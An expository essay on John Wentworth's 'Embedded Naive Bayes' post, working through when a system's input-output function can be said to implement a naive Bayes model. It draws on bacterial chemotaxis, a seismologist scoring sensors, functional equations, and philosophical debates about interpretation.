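# Embedded Naive Bayes: John Wentworth on when a system implements a probabilistic model

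## The question, and the simplest model to ask it about

A probabilistic model describes some part of the world by giving probabilities to what might be true there and to what an observer might see. Scientists often attribute such models to things that contain no written description of anything, such as bacteria, brains, financial markets and trained neural networks. In 2019 John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want of them), asked what exactly this could mean. If a system takes in data and produces output, is there a fact of the matter about whether it contains a particular probabilistic model? "Embedded Naive Bayes", his post on the question, works out an answer for the naive Bayes model, which is about the simplest model statisticians use.

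Wentworth published the post on the AI Alignment Forum on 22 August 2019. Pace (2019) records in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* that everyone at the summer fellows programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, had that whole day to write up ideas they had been thinking about. Wentworth wrote four posts. This one takes about three minutes to read, and he explained its purpose only in the comments.

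### A bacterium with no model marked in it

Part of the motivation came from biology. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth used the example of *E. coli* looking for sugar. When a sugar cube is in a pool of water, the sugar concentration falls with distance from it. A bacterium is so small that its readings of this gradient are extremely noisy, so it has to track the concentration over time. It keeps swimming while the trend is upward. When the trend turns downward, it stops, tumbles in place and heads off in a random direction. This process, which biologists call chemotaxis, is crude but brings a trayful of bacteria to the sugar fairly quickly.

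The noise is severe. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) cite their earlier finding that a typical cell gets about 0.01 bits of information per second in a centimetre-long gradient. At that rate, a cell needs about 100 seconds to collect one bit, the information in a fair coin flip. Most of the noise arises inside the cell. In shallow gradients, the cell's signalling activity carries at least a hundred times less information than the arriving molecules would allow.

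Biologists describe all this by saying that the cell collects information, keeps an internal model of its surroundings and makes decisions. Their working equations look quite different. Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, set out a widely used version, which has three lines:

a = 1 / (1 + e^f)

f = N(−αm + ln L)

dm/dt = F(a)

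Here L is the concentration of the attractant outside the cell, and a is the fraction of the cell's receptors that are active. The quantity f is the difference in free energy between a receptor's active and inactive states. The methylation level m measures a chemical modification of the receptors, N and α are positive constants, and F is a function that decreases as a grows. When L rises, activity drops at once and the cell tumbles less. Methylation then creeps up until activity is back at its resting value, whatever the new concentration happens to be, which is why the cell responds to changes in concentration and ignores its level. (In the interview Wentworth put this adaptation down to phosphate groups on the sensor molecule. In the standard model it is methylation.)

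Nothing in those three lines is labelled as a model of the surroundings, and no term stands for the sugar cube or for the proposition that the cell is now heading toward it. It is also unsafe to pick out a likely molecule and call its level the cell's estimate. Mattingly and colleagues warn against this because, although the activity of the signalling enzyme depends on the gradient, the cell may encode its estimate in the dynamics of several intermediate variables, for later steps to decode.

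Wentworth pressed the point with a thought experiment in a separate essay, *Embedded Agency*. Suppose biologists had a complete physical model of the bacterium, with every gene's function and every reaction rate, and could predict the result of every experiment. They should then be able to work out the cell's world-model, meaning whatever in the cell represents its surroundings and supports predictions about them. Wentworth asked which equations they would solve. A computational biology professor he had worked with replied, "Isn't that, like, the entire problem of biology?" Wentworth asked the same question about a trained neural network, where the engineers have every parameter and governing equation but still cannot read off the probabilistic model.

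In the comments to the 2019 post, Wentworth said he wanted to check whether systems optimized by evolution or gradient descent, such as cells and neural networks, approximate Bayesian inference on a causal model of their environment, and if so, on which model. Gradient descent is the standard procedure for training networks, and it adjusts their parameters in small steps to reduce error. He reasoned that a well-optimized system should approximate Bayesian inference on some causal model because there are general arguments that the best possible reasoning approximates Bayesian inference (updating probabilities on evidence by Bayes' rule), and because the environment works by cause and effect.

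One commenter on *Embedded Agency* objected that "approximates" was used so loosely there as to be deeply misleading, and that nobody should describe what a single neuron does as Bayesian reasoning, even approximately. Wentworth replied to a longer argument the commenter had linked to, about how little an agent's behaviour reveals of its goals. He said such arguments treat the system as a black box, and that once the box is open one can look at what it computes. That seems right, but it only helps someone who already knows what to look for inside. The bacterial evidence is mixed. Mattingly and colleagues report that *E. coli* climbs gradients at close to the highest speed possible with the information it has, but collects far less information than physics permits. Selection has evidently improved how the cell uses evidence, which is a decent reason to look for a Bayesian model in it but a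 poor reason to assume there is one.

### Bayes' rule and the naive Bayes model

Let θ stand for a claim about the world that the system cannot observe directly, such as "an earthquake is happening", and ¬θ for its denial. Let x stand for the data. Bayes' rule is

P[θ|x] = P[θ] · P[x|θ] / P[x]

P[θ] is the prior, the probability of the claim before seeing the data. P[x|θ] is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these data if the claim is true, and P[x] is the overall probability of the data. The result, P[θ|x], is the posterior, the probability of the claim after seeing the data.

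With many observations the likelihood becomes unmanageable. Twenty sensors that each report yes or no can produce over a million different patterns, and in general each pattern needs its own probability, once for θ and once more for ¬θ. The naive Bayes model gets rid of nearly all of this with one assumption, conditional independence: once θ is fixed, the observations carry no further information about each other. The likelihood then splits into a product,

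P[x|θ] = P[x₁|θ] · P[x₂|θ] · … · P[xₙ|θ]

and twenty sensors need twenty numbers for each case.

Observations can be conditionally independent and still be correlated. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, asks whether an unknown object speaks, wears clothes, has ten digits, has red blood and can be poisoned with hemlock. Each answer is evidence about all the others, since a thing that speaks Chinese is much more likely to wear clothes than a random thing, which might be a rock. But once you know that the thing is human, a missing finger is no evidence about whether the person wears clothes. The hidden cause, whether the thing is human, accounts for all or nearly all of the correlation. Yudkowsky says the method is called "naive" because the assumption of conditional independence usually isn't quite true, but pretending that it is simplifies the calculations enormously.

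The form of the model that matters for Wentworth comes from writing Bayes' rule once for θ and once for ¬θ and dividing the first by the second. P[x] cancels. Taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ln(P[θ|x] / P[¬θ|x]) = ln(P[θ] / P[¬θ]) + Σᵢ ln(P[xᵢ|θ] / P[xᵢ|¬θ])

The left side is the log odds of θ given the data, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that θ is true to the probability that it is false. Log odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)), so log odds of zero mean 50%. The first term on the right is the log odds before any data. Each term in the sum is the evidence score of one observation, the amount that observation, taken alone, adds to the log odds. A naive Bayes model weighs the evidence by adding these scores. A score is positive if the observation is more likely when θ is true, and negative if it is more likely when θ is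 false.

### The seismologist who adds up scores

Wentworth gives the example of a seismologist who knows no statistics. Earthquake sensors are spread over an area, all fallible and some better than others. The seismologist intuitively assigns each sensor two numbers, one for when it fires and one for when it doesn't, and at any moment adds up whichever numbers apply. A high total means an earthquake is probable.

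This is the log-odds formula with the labels missing. The seismologist's scores sit where the evidence scores go and the total sits where the log odds go, so anyone who takes the correspondence seriously can run it backwards and ask what the scores imply about the sensors. Call the score for firing s⁺ and the score for silence s⁻. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the sensor fires during an earthquake, and q the false-alarm rate, the probability that it fires when there is none. If the scores are evidence scores, then

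s⁺ = ln(d / q) and s⁻ = ln((1 − d) / (1 − q))

Two equations in two unknowns have a single solution here:

q = (1 − e^(s⁻)) / (e^(s⁺) − e^(s⁻)) and d = q · e^(s⁺)

Suppose the seismologist trusts the first sensor and gives it +2 for firing and −1 for silence. Those scores decode to a detection rate of about 67% and a false-alarm rate of about 9%. A second, shakier sensor gets +1 and −0.5, which decode to about 51% and 19%. The seismologist never wrote down any of these four percentages and might be surprised to see them. With even odds of an earthquake beforehand, the possible readings come out like this:

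| First sensor | Second sensor | Total score | Probability of an earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| fires | fires | 3 | 95% |
| fires | silent | 1.5 | 82% |
| silent | fires | 0 | 50% |
| silent | silent | −1.5 | 18% |

This reading assumes an even prior, which is absurd for earthquakes. If the chance of an earthquake at a given moment is one in a thousand, the prior log odds are about −6.9, and the same total of 1.5 leaves the probability below half a percent. The ranking of the four cases stays the same. The decoding also requires each sensor to have a positive score for firing and a negative one for silence, or the reverse if it fires less often during earthquakes. If the seismologist had given a sensor +2 for firing and +1 for silence, the formula would return a negative false-alarm rate, because a sensor can't provide evidence for an earthquake both when it fires and when it stays silent.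 Part of each score would have to move into the prior before the rest could be read as evidence.

Wentworth's main point about the example is that the seismologist is implicitly using this model whether or not it is any good. The scores may be badly calibrated, and the independence assumption may be false. Suppose the second sensor is an exact copy of the first and fails whenever the first one fails. If both fire, each scores +2, and the total of 4 raises an even prior to about 98%. A reasoner who knew about the duplication would count the evidence once and stop at about 88%. The seismologist's mistake is treating the two sensors as independent. We can identify that mistake only after settling which model the procedure corresponds to, a question Wentworth keeps separate from whether the model fits the world.

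Arrangements like this arise even where nobody planned them. Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2008 that a unit in a neural network can be exactly equivalent to naive Bayes if it adds up weighted inputs, passes the total through an S-shaped logistic curve, and has weights that match the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. The logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−L)), is the function that turns log odds L into a probability.

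It is also, up to a sign, the first of the three equations for the bacterial chemistry. Nakamura and Kobayashi modeled a cell that moves up or down a gradient along a line, reverses at random, and gets only noisy readings of the concentration. They derived the best possible way to update the probability that the cell is heading down. Leaving noise aside, the resulting equations have the same form as the three chemical ones. Receptor activity corresponds to the posterior probability, the free-energy difference to the log odds, and methylation to a term that draws the probability back toward its long-run value, since the cell may have reversed after the older evidence arrived. Strictly, this model is related to naive Bayes but is not an instance of it, because the hidden cause changes while the evidence is still coming in.

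The derivation also predicts the shape of the feedback function F, which the chemical model does not specify. With two adjustable parameters, the predicted curve agrees well with the one experimenters had inferred from measurements on cells. One fitted parameter gives the prior probability that the cell is swimming the wrong way, about 28%. The other gives the expected rate at which the cell's heading flips. The chemistry implies a rate of about 0.03 per second, much lower than the 0.3 to 1 suggested by observations of tumbling. Nakamura and Kobayashi offer several explanations, including that laboratory conditions differ from the wild and that the network's structure may be optimal even though its parameters are not. If the last explanation is right, the bacterium, like the seismologist, has an identifiable model with some poor parameter values.

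Their task was easier, though, because they chose the hidden variable themselves, built the ideal reasoner for it and then compared that reasoner with the chemistry. McGregor, Vasas and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Associative Learning in Chemical Networks*, evolved simulated chemical networks to learn whether one chemical pulse predicts another, and then asked how closely a weighted sum of the concentrations could track the ideal Bayesian posterior. They also knew what the posterior was about, since they had designed the environments. Wentworth's question supplies only the function from data to output. θ is a hypothetical something in the environment, and one has to solve for the model.

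## The equation that defines an embedded model

Wentworth's system takes in data x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and computes an output f(x). For the seismologist, f(x) is the total score.

The first step in looking for a model here is to read f(x) as an encoding of a probability distribution over θ. Wentworth writes this distribution as P[θ; f(x)], where the semicolon means "with parameters". If θ is a yes-or-no variable, one number specifies the distribution, and f(x) could be the probability of "yes", the log odds, or the position of a needle on a dial. If θ is a quantity such as a temperature, f(x) might be a mean and a variance.

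Then comes the real assertion, which is that this distribution is the same one a naive Bayes reasoner would arrive at after seeing x:

P[θ; f(x)] = P[θ|x] = (1/Z) · P[θ] · P[x₁|θ] · … · P[xₙ|θ]

Z is the normalising constant, the P[x] of Bayes' rule. Despite the name it changes with x, and it mixes all the inputs together, but as before it cancels in the odds:

ln(P[θ; f(x)] / P[¬θ; f(x)]) = ln(P[θ] / P[¬θ]) + Σᵢ ln(P[xᵢ|θ] / P[xᵢ|¬θ])

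At this point Wentworth drops the probability notation to make it clear what kind of problem this is. The left side depends on x only through f(x), so call it G_θ(f(x)). The first term on the right does not depend on the data at all, so call it c_θ. Each term in the sum depends on a single input, so call it g_i^θ(xᵢ). The result is the embedding equation:

G_θ(f(x)) = c_θ + Σᵢ g_i^θ(xᵢ), for every x and every θ

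The function f is known, since it is whatever the system computes, but G, the gᵢ and c are unknown. A solution can be translated back into probabilities. The decoding function G turns the output into log odds, each gᵢ gives the evidence scores for one input, and c gives the prior. If there is no solution, f does not embed a naive Bayes model.

According to *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Peirce proposed the gᵢ in 1878, calling them "weights of evidence" because they add up like weights on a scale, and several people, including Turing, rediscovered them independently. People usually compute the weights from known probabilities, whereas Wentworth starts from the output and looks for weights that could have produced it.

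### Pexider's equation

An equation whose unknowns are functions is a functional equation. The best-known one is Cauchy's, g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y), whose only continuous solutions are g(x) = ax. Pexider's equation lets the three functions differ:

G(x + y) = g(x) + h(y)

This adds very little freedom. The continuous solutions are still straight lines with the same slope, and only their intercepts can differ. Wentworth describes the embedding equation as a variant of Pexider's, with an arbitrary f(x) in place of x + y. For details, he refers readers to chapter 3 of János Aczél's textbook *Lectures on Functional Equations and Their Applications*, which MacTutor's *Books by János Aczél* dates to 1966. The MAA lists the chapter as "Equations with Several Unknown Functions".

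Wentworth gives the obvious solution for the seismologist's total, in which G leaves the total unchanged, c is zero, and each gᵢ is the sensor's score. He adds that there are others. If the scores can vary continuously, Pexider's result shows that G(t) must be at + b, so an interpreter can choose only a prior and a unit. The choice of unit matters quite a bit. With an even prior, a total of 3 means a probability of 95% if a is 1 and 82% if a is one half.

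### A test for smooth functions

Suppose f is smooth and puts out a single number, and suppose G is smooth and strictly monotone, meaning that it always rises or always falls. Differentiating the embedding equation with respect to xᵢ gives

G′(f(x)) · ∂f/∂xᵢ = gᵢ′(xᵢ)

G′ is unknown, but it is the same for every input. Dividing the equation for xᵢ by the equation for xⱼ removes it:

(∂f/∂xᵢ) / (∂f/∂xⱼ) = gᵢ′(xᵢ) / gⱼ′(xⱼ)

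The right side involves only xᵢ and xⱼ, so with three or more inputs there is a test that doesn't require guessing G. In a naive Bayes model, the ratio of the output's partial derivatives with respect to any two inputs must not depend on any other input. This ratio gives the rate at which xⱼ must change to offset a small change in xᵢ and keep the output the same.

Passing the test is also enough, at least locally and where none of the partial derivatives is zero. If no ratio involves a third input, there are functions hᵢ, each of a single input, such that the ratio for xᵢ and xⱼ is always hᵢ(xᵢ)/hⱼ(xⱼ). Integrating each hᵢ and adding the results gives a sum S(x) whose partial derivatives are proportional to those of f at every point. *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (Matsumura and Otani, 2024) summarises a 1964 lemma by Goldman and Uzawa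 that covers this situation: if the surfaces on which the function is constant are connected, f is a transformation of S, f = T(S). Inverting T gives G.

With only two inputs there is no third one to check, so every function would pass. The condition that does the work there is

∂²/∂x₁∂x₂ ln(f₁ / f₂) = 0

where f₁ and f₂ are the two partial derivatives. It holds when the logarithm of the exchange rate splits into a part for x₁ and a part for x₂. Both conditions appear in Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, an economics paper in which the inputs are people's utilities and the question is whether one further person's utility is, up to a monotone transformation, a sum of functions of the others'. They point out that whether such an index is zero depends only on how the function orders its inputs, and not on the scale it uses. That is welcome here. A seismologist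 who writes down e to the power of the total, instead of the total, has the same model.

Here is how four functions fare:

| f(x) | Range of inputs | Ratio of partial derivatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂·x₃ | all positive | f₁/f₂ = x₂/x₁, and similarly for the other pairs | passes, with G = ln |
| x₁^x₂ | x₁ > 1, x₂ > 0 | f₁/f₂ = x₂/(x₁ ln x₁) | passes, with G = ln ln |
| x₁·x₂ + x₃ | all positive | f₁/f₃ = x₂ | fails |
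| x₁^(x₂^x₃) | x₁ > 1, x₂ > 1, x₃ > 0 | f₁/f₂ = x₂/(x₁·x₃·ln x₁) | fails |

Taking logarithms turns the first two into sums. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and taking the logarithm of x₁^x₂ twice gives ln x₂ + ln ln x₁. But if x₁ can be either above or below 1, raising the exponent x₂ increases the output for some values of x₁ and decreases it for others. The same change in x₂ would then have to be evidence for θ in some cases and against it in others, which no evidence score allows.

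Arithmetic also shows that x₁·x₂ + x₃ does not embed a naive Bayes model. When x₂ is 1, the inputs (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) both give 3, so raising x₁ from 1 to 2 would have to add exactly as much evidence as raising x₃ from 1 to 2. In a naive Bayes model, the two outputs would stay equal for any other value of x₂, because x₂ adds the same amount of evidence in both cases. But when x₂ is 3, the outputs are 7 and 5.

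The last function in the table is Wentworth's own example of one that embeds no naive Bayes model. Taking its logarithm twice gives x₃·ln x₂ + ln ln x₁, a product of two terms plus a third, so it fails for the same reason as the function above it. Failures like this could be easy to miss in practice, because the function passes when any one of its three inputs is held fixed and only the other two vary. An experimenter who varied the inputs two at a time, always keeping the third at the same setting, would find a naive Bayes model every time.

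Economists also have a version that needs no derivatives. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) gives the standard result, which goes back to Debreu in 1959, in terms of preferences over bundles. For a system's output, the condition would be that when two input patterns have the same value for one input, changing that shared value never changes which pattern gets the higher output. If at least three inputs affect the output and some regularity conditions hold, this is enough for an additive form. The form is unique up to the choice of unit and starting point, as with Pexider's equation.

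### The constant solution

As Wentworth stated it, the embedding equation has a solution for every f. A commenter on the post asked what prevents G and the gᵢ from being constants, and nothing does. If every gᵢ is zero and G returns c for every output, both sides are equal for all x. This solution represents a reasoner who has a prior and thinks that none of the inputs is related to θ. Wentworth's claim that the equation has no solutions for x₁^(x₂^x₃) is therefore false if taken literally.

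Wentworth agreed that he had left out some assumptions, mainly, he said, because he wasn't yet convinced which ones were right. The simplest is Aczél's, that the functions are monotonic. They have to be strictly monotonic, because a constant function also counts as monotonic in the weak sense. But as far as Wentworth could tell, people usually choose that assumption "more for mathematical convenience than for any principled reason". He wanted an assumption that would rule out the trivial solution, but didn't know what it should be.

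One candidate for a principled reason comes from 1980s work on expert systems. In *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates*, a paper from that period, Heckerman (2013) lists properties that a measure of change in belief should have. The prior belief and the change should determine the new belief, and the changes from two pieces of evidence should combine into a single change through some function g. Both results must increase when either input increases. The grouping of three pieces of evidence also shouldn't matter, so g(g(x, y), z) = g(x, g(y, z)). Aczél proved that any continuous and monotone g that satisfies this equation is addition on some transformed scale. With a further assumption about independent evidence, Heckerman shows that in a probabilistic setting the measure must be the likelihood ratio or a monotone transformation of it.

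In that argument, monotonicity means that stronger support from one observation, with the rest unchanged, should leave you more convinced. But Heckerman assumes that the numbers measure belief, which is what is in doubt for Wentworth's f. A reason closer to Wentworth's purpose might be that different outputs should correspond to different degrees of belief. For a continuous G on an interval, this is equivalent to strict monotonicity. This requirement is strong because it excludes any system whose output also varies with something irrelevant to θ, as the outputs of evolved systems probably often do.

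### When the output is only yes or no

The constant solution is sometimes the only one, even if we don't assume monotonicity. Suppose two sensors each report 0 or 1, and the system outputs 0 or 1. Whatever the evidence scores are, the log odds for readings (0, 0) and (1, 1) must have the same sum as the log odds for (0, 1) and (1, 0), because each pair of readings uses every score exactly once.

If the system computes AND, it outputs 1 only when both sensors read 1. The rule becomes G(0) + G(1) = G(0) + G(0), so G(1) = G(0). If it computes XOR, it outputs 1 when exactly one sensor reads 1. The rule becomes G(0) + G(0) = G(1) + G(1), so again G(1) = G(0). In both cases G is constant, and so are the scores.

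The seismologist could connect an alarm to the same two sensors as before, whose possible totals were 3, 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and set it to ring when the total goes above 2. Only the total of 3 is high enough, so the alarm computes AND: it rings only when both sensors fire. The score embeds a naive Bayes model but the alarm does not, even though the alarm only compares the score with a threshold. Lowering the threshold to 1 would make the alarm embed one too, but only because it would then ring exactly when the first sensor fires and ignore the second.

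In general, if two inputs both carry evidence, their scores add up to at least three different totals, which a yes-or-no output can't represent with only two values. So whether a system embeds the model depends on which part of it we treat as the output. A bacterium either tumbles or keeps swimming, and a model present in its chemistry could easily be absent from that behavior.

All this assumes that log odds are finite. If a working sensor can never stay silent during an earthquake, silence has a score of minus infinity. AND then passes, because an output of 0 decodes to certainty that there is no earthquake and an output of 1 decodes to finite log odds. XOR still fails, because a reading with an infinite score would determine the result regardless of the other sensor, but in XOR the other sensor can always flip the output.

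AND does meet a weaker standard, which only requires a classifier to pick the likelier class. Rish, Hellerstein and Thathachar proved in *An analysis of data characteristics that affect naive Bayes performance* that a naive Bayes classifier is optimal for any two-class concept that puts exactly one example in class 0. OR is such a concept, and so is AND if the class labels are swapped. The embedding equation is stricter because it requires the output to match the log odds for every input.

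### When θ has more than two values

Wentworth meant the equation to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no claims, but the derivation has a flaw when θ can take more than two values. It compares θ with ¬θ and splits the likelihood into a product for both. A naive Bayes model assumes that the observations are independent given each particular value of θ. This justifies the split when θ has two values, because ¬θ is then the other value, but with more values ¬θ is a mixture of several, and the observations are usually not independent given a mixture.

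Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, illustrates this with two instruments that measure the same quantity with small, independent errors. One reading doesn't help you predict the other if you know the true value, but it helps a lot if you know only that the true value is *not* some particular number, because both readings will be close to the true value.

*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013) makes the same point with three hypotheses about an urn. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10%, 50% or 90% of the balls in an urn are white, each with probability one third, and you draw balls and put them back. Let θ be the claim that 50% of the balls are white. A white ball has a probability of 50% if θ is true, and also 50% if it is false, because the other two cases average out, so its evidence score is zero. Adding the scores for two white balls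 also gives zero. But the probability of drawing two white balls is 25% if θ is true and 41% if it is false, so drawing them lowers the probability of θ from 33% to about 23%.

Requiring the observations to be independent given ¬θ as well doesn't help. Johnson proved that if there are more than two mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses, and the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and given its denial, then at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any one hypothesis. Such a model could not accumulate evidence, which is its purpose.

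The repair is to measure the odds against one fixed reference value, θ₀:

ln(P[θ|x] / P[θ₀|x]) = ln(P[θ] / P[θ₀]) + Σᵢ ln(P[xᵢ|θ] / P[xᵢ|θ₀])

Now each likelihood on the right is conditional on a single value of θ, so both split into products and the sum is exact. With the 10% urn as the reference, every white ball adds ln 5, or about 1.6, to the log odds of the 50% urn, and ln 9, or about 2.2, to those of the 90% urn, regardless of how many balls came before. Wentworth himself wrote the odds this way in a 2021 theorem about sufficient statistics. The embedding equation keeps its form, and the derivative test still applies for each θ separately. Only the translation back into probabilities changes, because G, the gᵢ and c now describe θ relative to θ₀.

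## Whether a solution shows that the system uses the model

In October 2019, about two months after the post, Wentworth cited it in reply to a comment on another of his essays. That essay urged researchers to study real systems that behave somewhat like agents, such as bacteria and financial markets, and to work out what they want and how they model the world. The commenter doubted that there is any such thing as *the* wants or *the* ontology (the set of things a world-model is about) of *E. coli*. The commenter argued that people ascribe these to the bacterium because it helps them think about a complicated world, and that several different ascriptions might each have advantages, with no clear winner. Wentworth replied that his post on naive Bayes had given a "completely unambiguous sense" in which a particular probabilistic model of the world is present in some systems and absent from others.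 He added that this notion is stable under approximation, and concluded that one can at least sometimes say objectively that a system uses a particular ontology.

The commenter was drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's position for people working on AI safety, recommends that they stop debating whether a system is an agent and ask how much sense it makes to consider it one, given the information they have. Someone commenting on the original post had already suggested "The Intentional Stance towards Naive Bayes" as a title, before deciding that it wasn't right either.

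The commenter also argued that too many models would fit. If you check whether some known class of models predicts a part of the world containing a human surprisingly well, you will find several matches. A human together with a phone is also fairly predictable, and so is a human described in slightly more or less detail. The commenter thought that picking whichever model does best would be simple but wrong. Wentworth expected the problem to be much less severe than it looks, because he thought only a few ways of simplifying a system are natural.

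Wentworth is partly correct: if G must be strictly monotone, x₁·x₂·x₃ satisfies the embedding equation and x₁·x₂ + x₃ does not, whatever stance anyone takes. A follower of Dennett could accept this. The disagreement is about whether a solution to the equation shows that the system uses the model.

### When the decoding function does the inference

Suppose the seismologist has an assistant who just keeps a log. Each of the two sensors reports 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't, and the assistant writes down

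f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂

The four possible readings give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each entry records exactly which sensors fired. The decoding function G can then be a lookup table. Let c be the log odds of an earthquake when both sensors are silent, and let a and b be the amounts by which the log odds rise when the first or the second sensor fires instead. The table is

G(0) = c, G(1) = c + a, G(2) = c + b, G(3) = c + a + b

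This satisfies the embedding equation for any a, b and c, so the log embeds every naive Bayes model of the two sensors. One of these models gives the seismologist's scores, with entries of −1.5, 1.5, 0 and 3. But the assistant hasn't weighed any evidence. All the inference is in G, which the interpreter supplies. A different table would decode the same log into the conclusions of a model in which the sensors tend to fail together, so the log isn't evidence for naive Bayes over rival models either.

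Requiring G to be strictly increasing means that b > a > 0, which rules out the seismologist's own model, where the first sensor matters more. It still leaves infinitely many models, since the second sensor's firing could count for 1% more than the first's or a thousand times more. For continuous inputs, Pexider's result left only a prior and a unit to choose. There, different combinations of readings give the same output, which fixes how much one sensor counts relative to another. No two combinations in the assistant's log give the same output, so the log doesn't fix this ratio.

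### Units, priors and what θ refers to

The choice of unit also changes how reliable the sensors are in the model. Doubling all the seismologist's scores raises the chance of an earthquake from 82% to 95%. It also raises the first sensor's detection rate from about 67% to 87% and cuts its false-alarm rate from 9% to 1.6%.

We might not be able to work out the unit from what the seismologist does. Suppose the rule is to evacuate whenever the total is above −1. With the original scores, this is the right rule for someone who thinks a missed earthquake is about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If the scores are doubled, the same evacuations are right for someone who thinks it is about 7.4 times as bad. So someone with moderate trust in the sensors and a moderate fear of earthquakes would evacuate at the same times as someone with more of both. To tell them apart, we would need to know the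 stakes independently, or watch the seismologist choose under several different stakes.

Constants can also move between the prior and the evidence. Suppose we add 0.5 to both of the first sensor's scores, making them +2.5 and −0.5, and subtract 0.5 from the prior log odds. Every posterior stays the same, but the prior probability of an earthquake falls from 50% to 38%, and the sensor's detection and false-alarm rates become about 41% and 3.4%. The sensor fires 38% of the time under the original model and 18% under the new one. Counting how often it fires would show which model fits the world better, but not which one the seismologist has. The embedding equation can't distinguish the two models because it compares odds, and P[x], the model's overall probability for the data, cancels out.

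The equation also doesn't determine that θ refers to an earthquake. The same scores would work for blasting at a nearby quarry if the sensors responded to blasting at the same rates. With their signs reversed, the scores would work for the absence of an earthquake. To find out what θ refers to, we have to look beyond f, at what usually sets the sensors off or at why someone installed them.

Philosophers of computation have argued over a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that steps through a finite set of states. A rock is never in the same physical state twice, so an interpreter can label its successive states with whatever sequence the automaton goes through. John Searle likewise said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving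 molecules in it had the right structure. David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if it *would* also behave correctly in other states and with other inputs, and if the parts of a complex computational state correspond to separate parts of the physical system. Wentworth's equation already meets the requirement about other inputs, since it must hold for every x. But it doesn't require the output to have a matching structure, so G can use f(x) as an arbitrary label, much as Putnam's interpreter uses the states of the rock.

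Michael Rescorla's answer bears more on θ. He argued that some computations depend on what the symbols mean as well as on the right causal structure. Two physically identical machines might manipulate numerals in the same way, one in a community that writes numbers in base 10 and the other in one that uses base 13, and only one of them would be computing the intended function of those numbers. If that's right, two identical bacteria could in principle have models of different things, and we couldn't discover this by working on f.

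### Approximate solutions

Wentworth gave no proof that the notion is stable under approximation. If we fix G in advance, it is easy to give one. Take two inputs, and let G leave the output unchanged. If f is a sum of one function of x₁ and one of x₂, then for any values

f(x₁, x₂) + f(u, v) = f(x₁, v) + f(u, x₂)

If f always satisfies this condition to within ε, then for any fixed u and v, f(x₁, x₂) is within ε of f(x₁, v) + f(u, x₂) − f(u, v), which is a sum of the required kind. An approximate solution is therefore close to an exact one.

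If we can choose G freely, this breaks down. AND, which outputs 1 only when both sensors fire, had only the constant solution. Now add a faint trace of the individual readings:

f(x) = AND(x₁, x₂) + 0.01x₁ + 0.02x₂

The outputs are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1.03. None has moved by more than 0.03, but all four are now different, so this function embeds every naive Bayes model of the two sensors, just as the assistant's log does. Another problem is that any function comes as close as you like to satisfying the equation if you make G and the scores small enough, because they are then close to the constant solution.

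A useful definition of an approximate embedding would therefore have to limit both the error relative to the amount of evidence and the steepness of G. To turn the difference between 0 and 0.01 into three units of log odds, G needs a slope of 300, so noise of 0.01 in the output would also shift the supposed belief by three units. Limiting steepness seems better justified than requiring only that G be monotonic, since any part of a real system that reads the output has to tolerate noise.

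### Beliefs that have to keep updating

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, require more of an interpretation. They start with a machine whose internal state changes, perhaps randomly, as inputs arrive. An interpretation assigns each state y a belief ψ(y), which is a probability distribution over some hidden variable, and adds a model of how that variable produces the inputs. The beliefs then have to change as Bayes' rule requires whenever the machine changes state. If the hidden variable θ stays fixed and everything is finite, the condition is

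ψ(y′)[θ] = ψ(y)[θ] · P[s|θ] / Σₜ ψ(y)[t] · P[s|t]

where t runs over the possible values of θ. This has to hold for every state y, every input s that the belief in y allows for, and every state y′ that the machine might move to next.

This rules out some systems that pass Wentworth's test. One example is a light that is on if a sensor fired at its latest reading and off if it didn't. For a single reading, the light embeds a naive Bayes model with any evidence scores you choose. But if the light is on and the sensor fires again, the belief in an earthquake should rise further, while the light stays on. The same state has to represent the same belief, so as long as the belief allows for both readings and θ doesn't change between them, the only interpretation left is a trivial one in which neither firing nor silence is evidence.

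Virgo and colleagues give an example of a machine that does pass. It watches a series of coin flips and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. They interpret it as inferring which of two specific biases the coin has. This difference is enough only if the two biases mirror each other, such as 60% heads and 40% heads. Each head then adds ln 1.5 to the log odds of the 60% coin, and each tail subtracts the same amount. But 90% and 10% work just as well, with steps of ln 9. If the two biases start out equally likely, a lead of three heads means 77% confidence in the 60% coin on the first interpretation and 99.9% confidence in the 90% coin on the second. Both interpretations update perfectly forever, so the stronger condition still leaves the choice of unit open.

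The assistant's log survives it too, if the assistant keeps every entry. When a machine stores its whole history, we can assign each history the correct posterior under any model, and adding an entry always produces the correct update. Machines that keep more information tend to allow more interpretations. For example, Virgo and colleagues' other coin machine counts heads and tails separately. They interpret it as inferring the coin's bias from the full range of possibilities, and suggest that the interpretation with just two biases can also apply to it.

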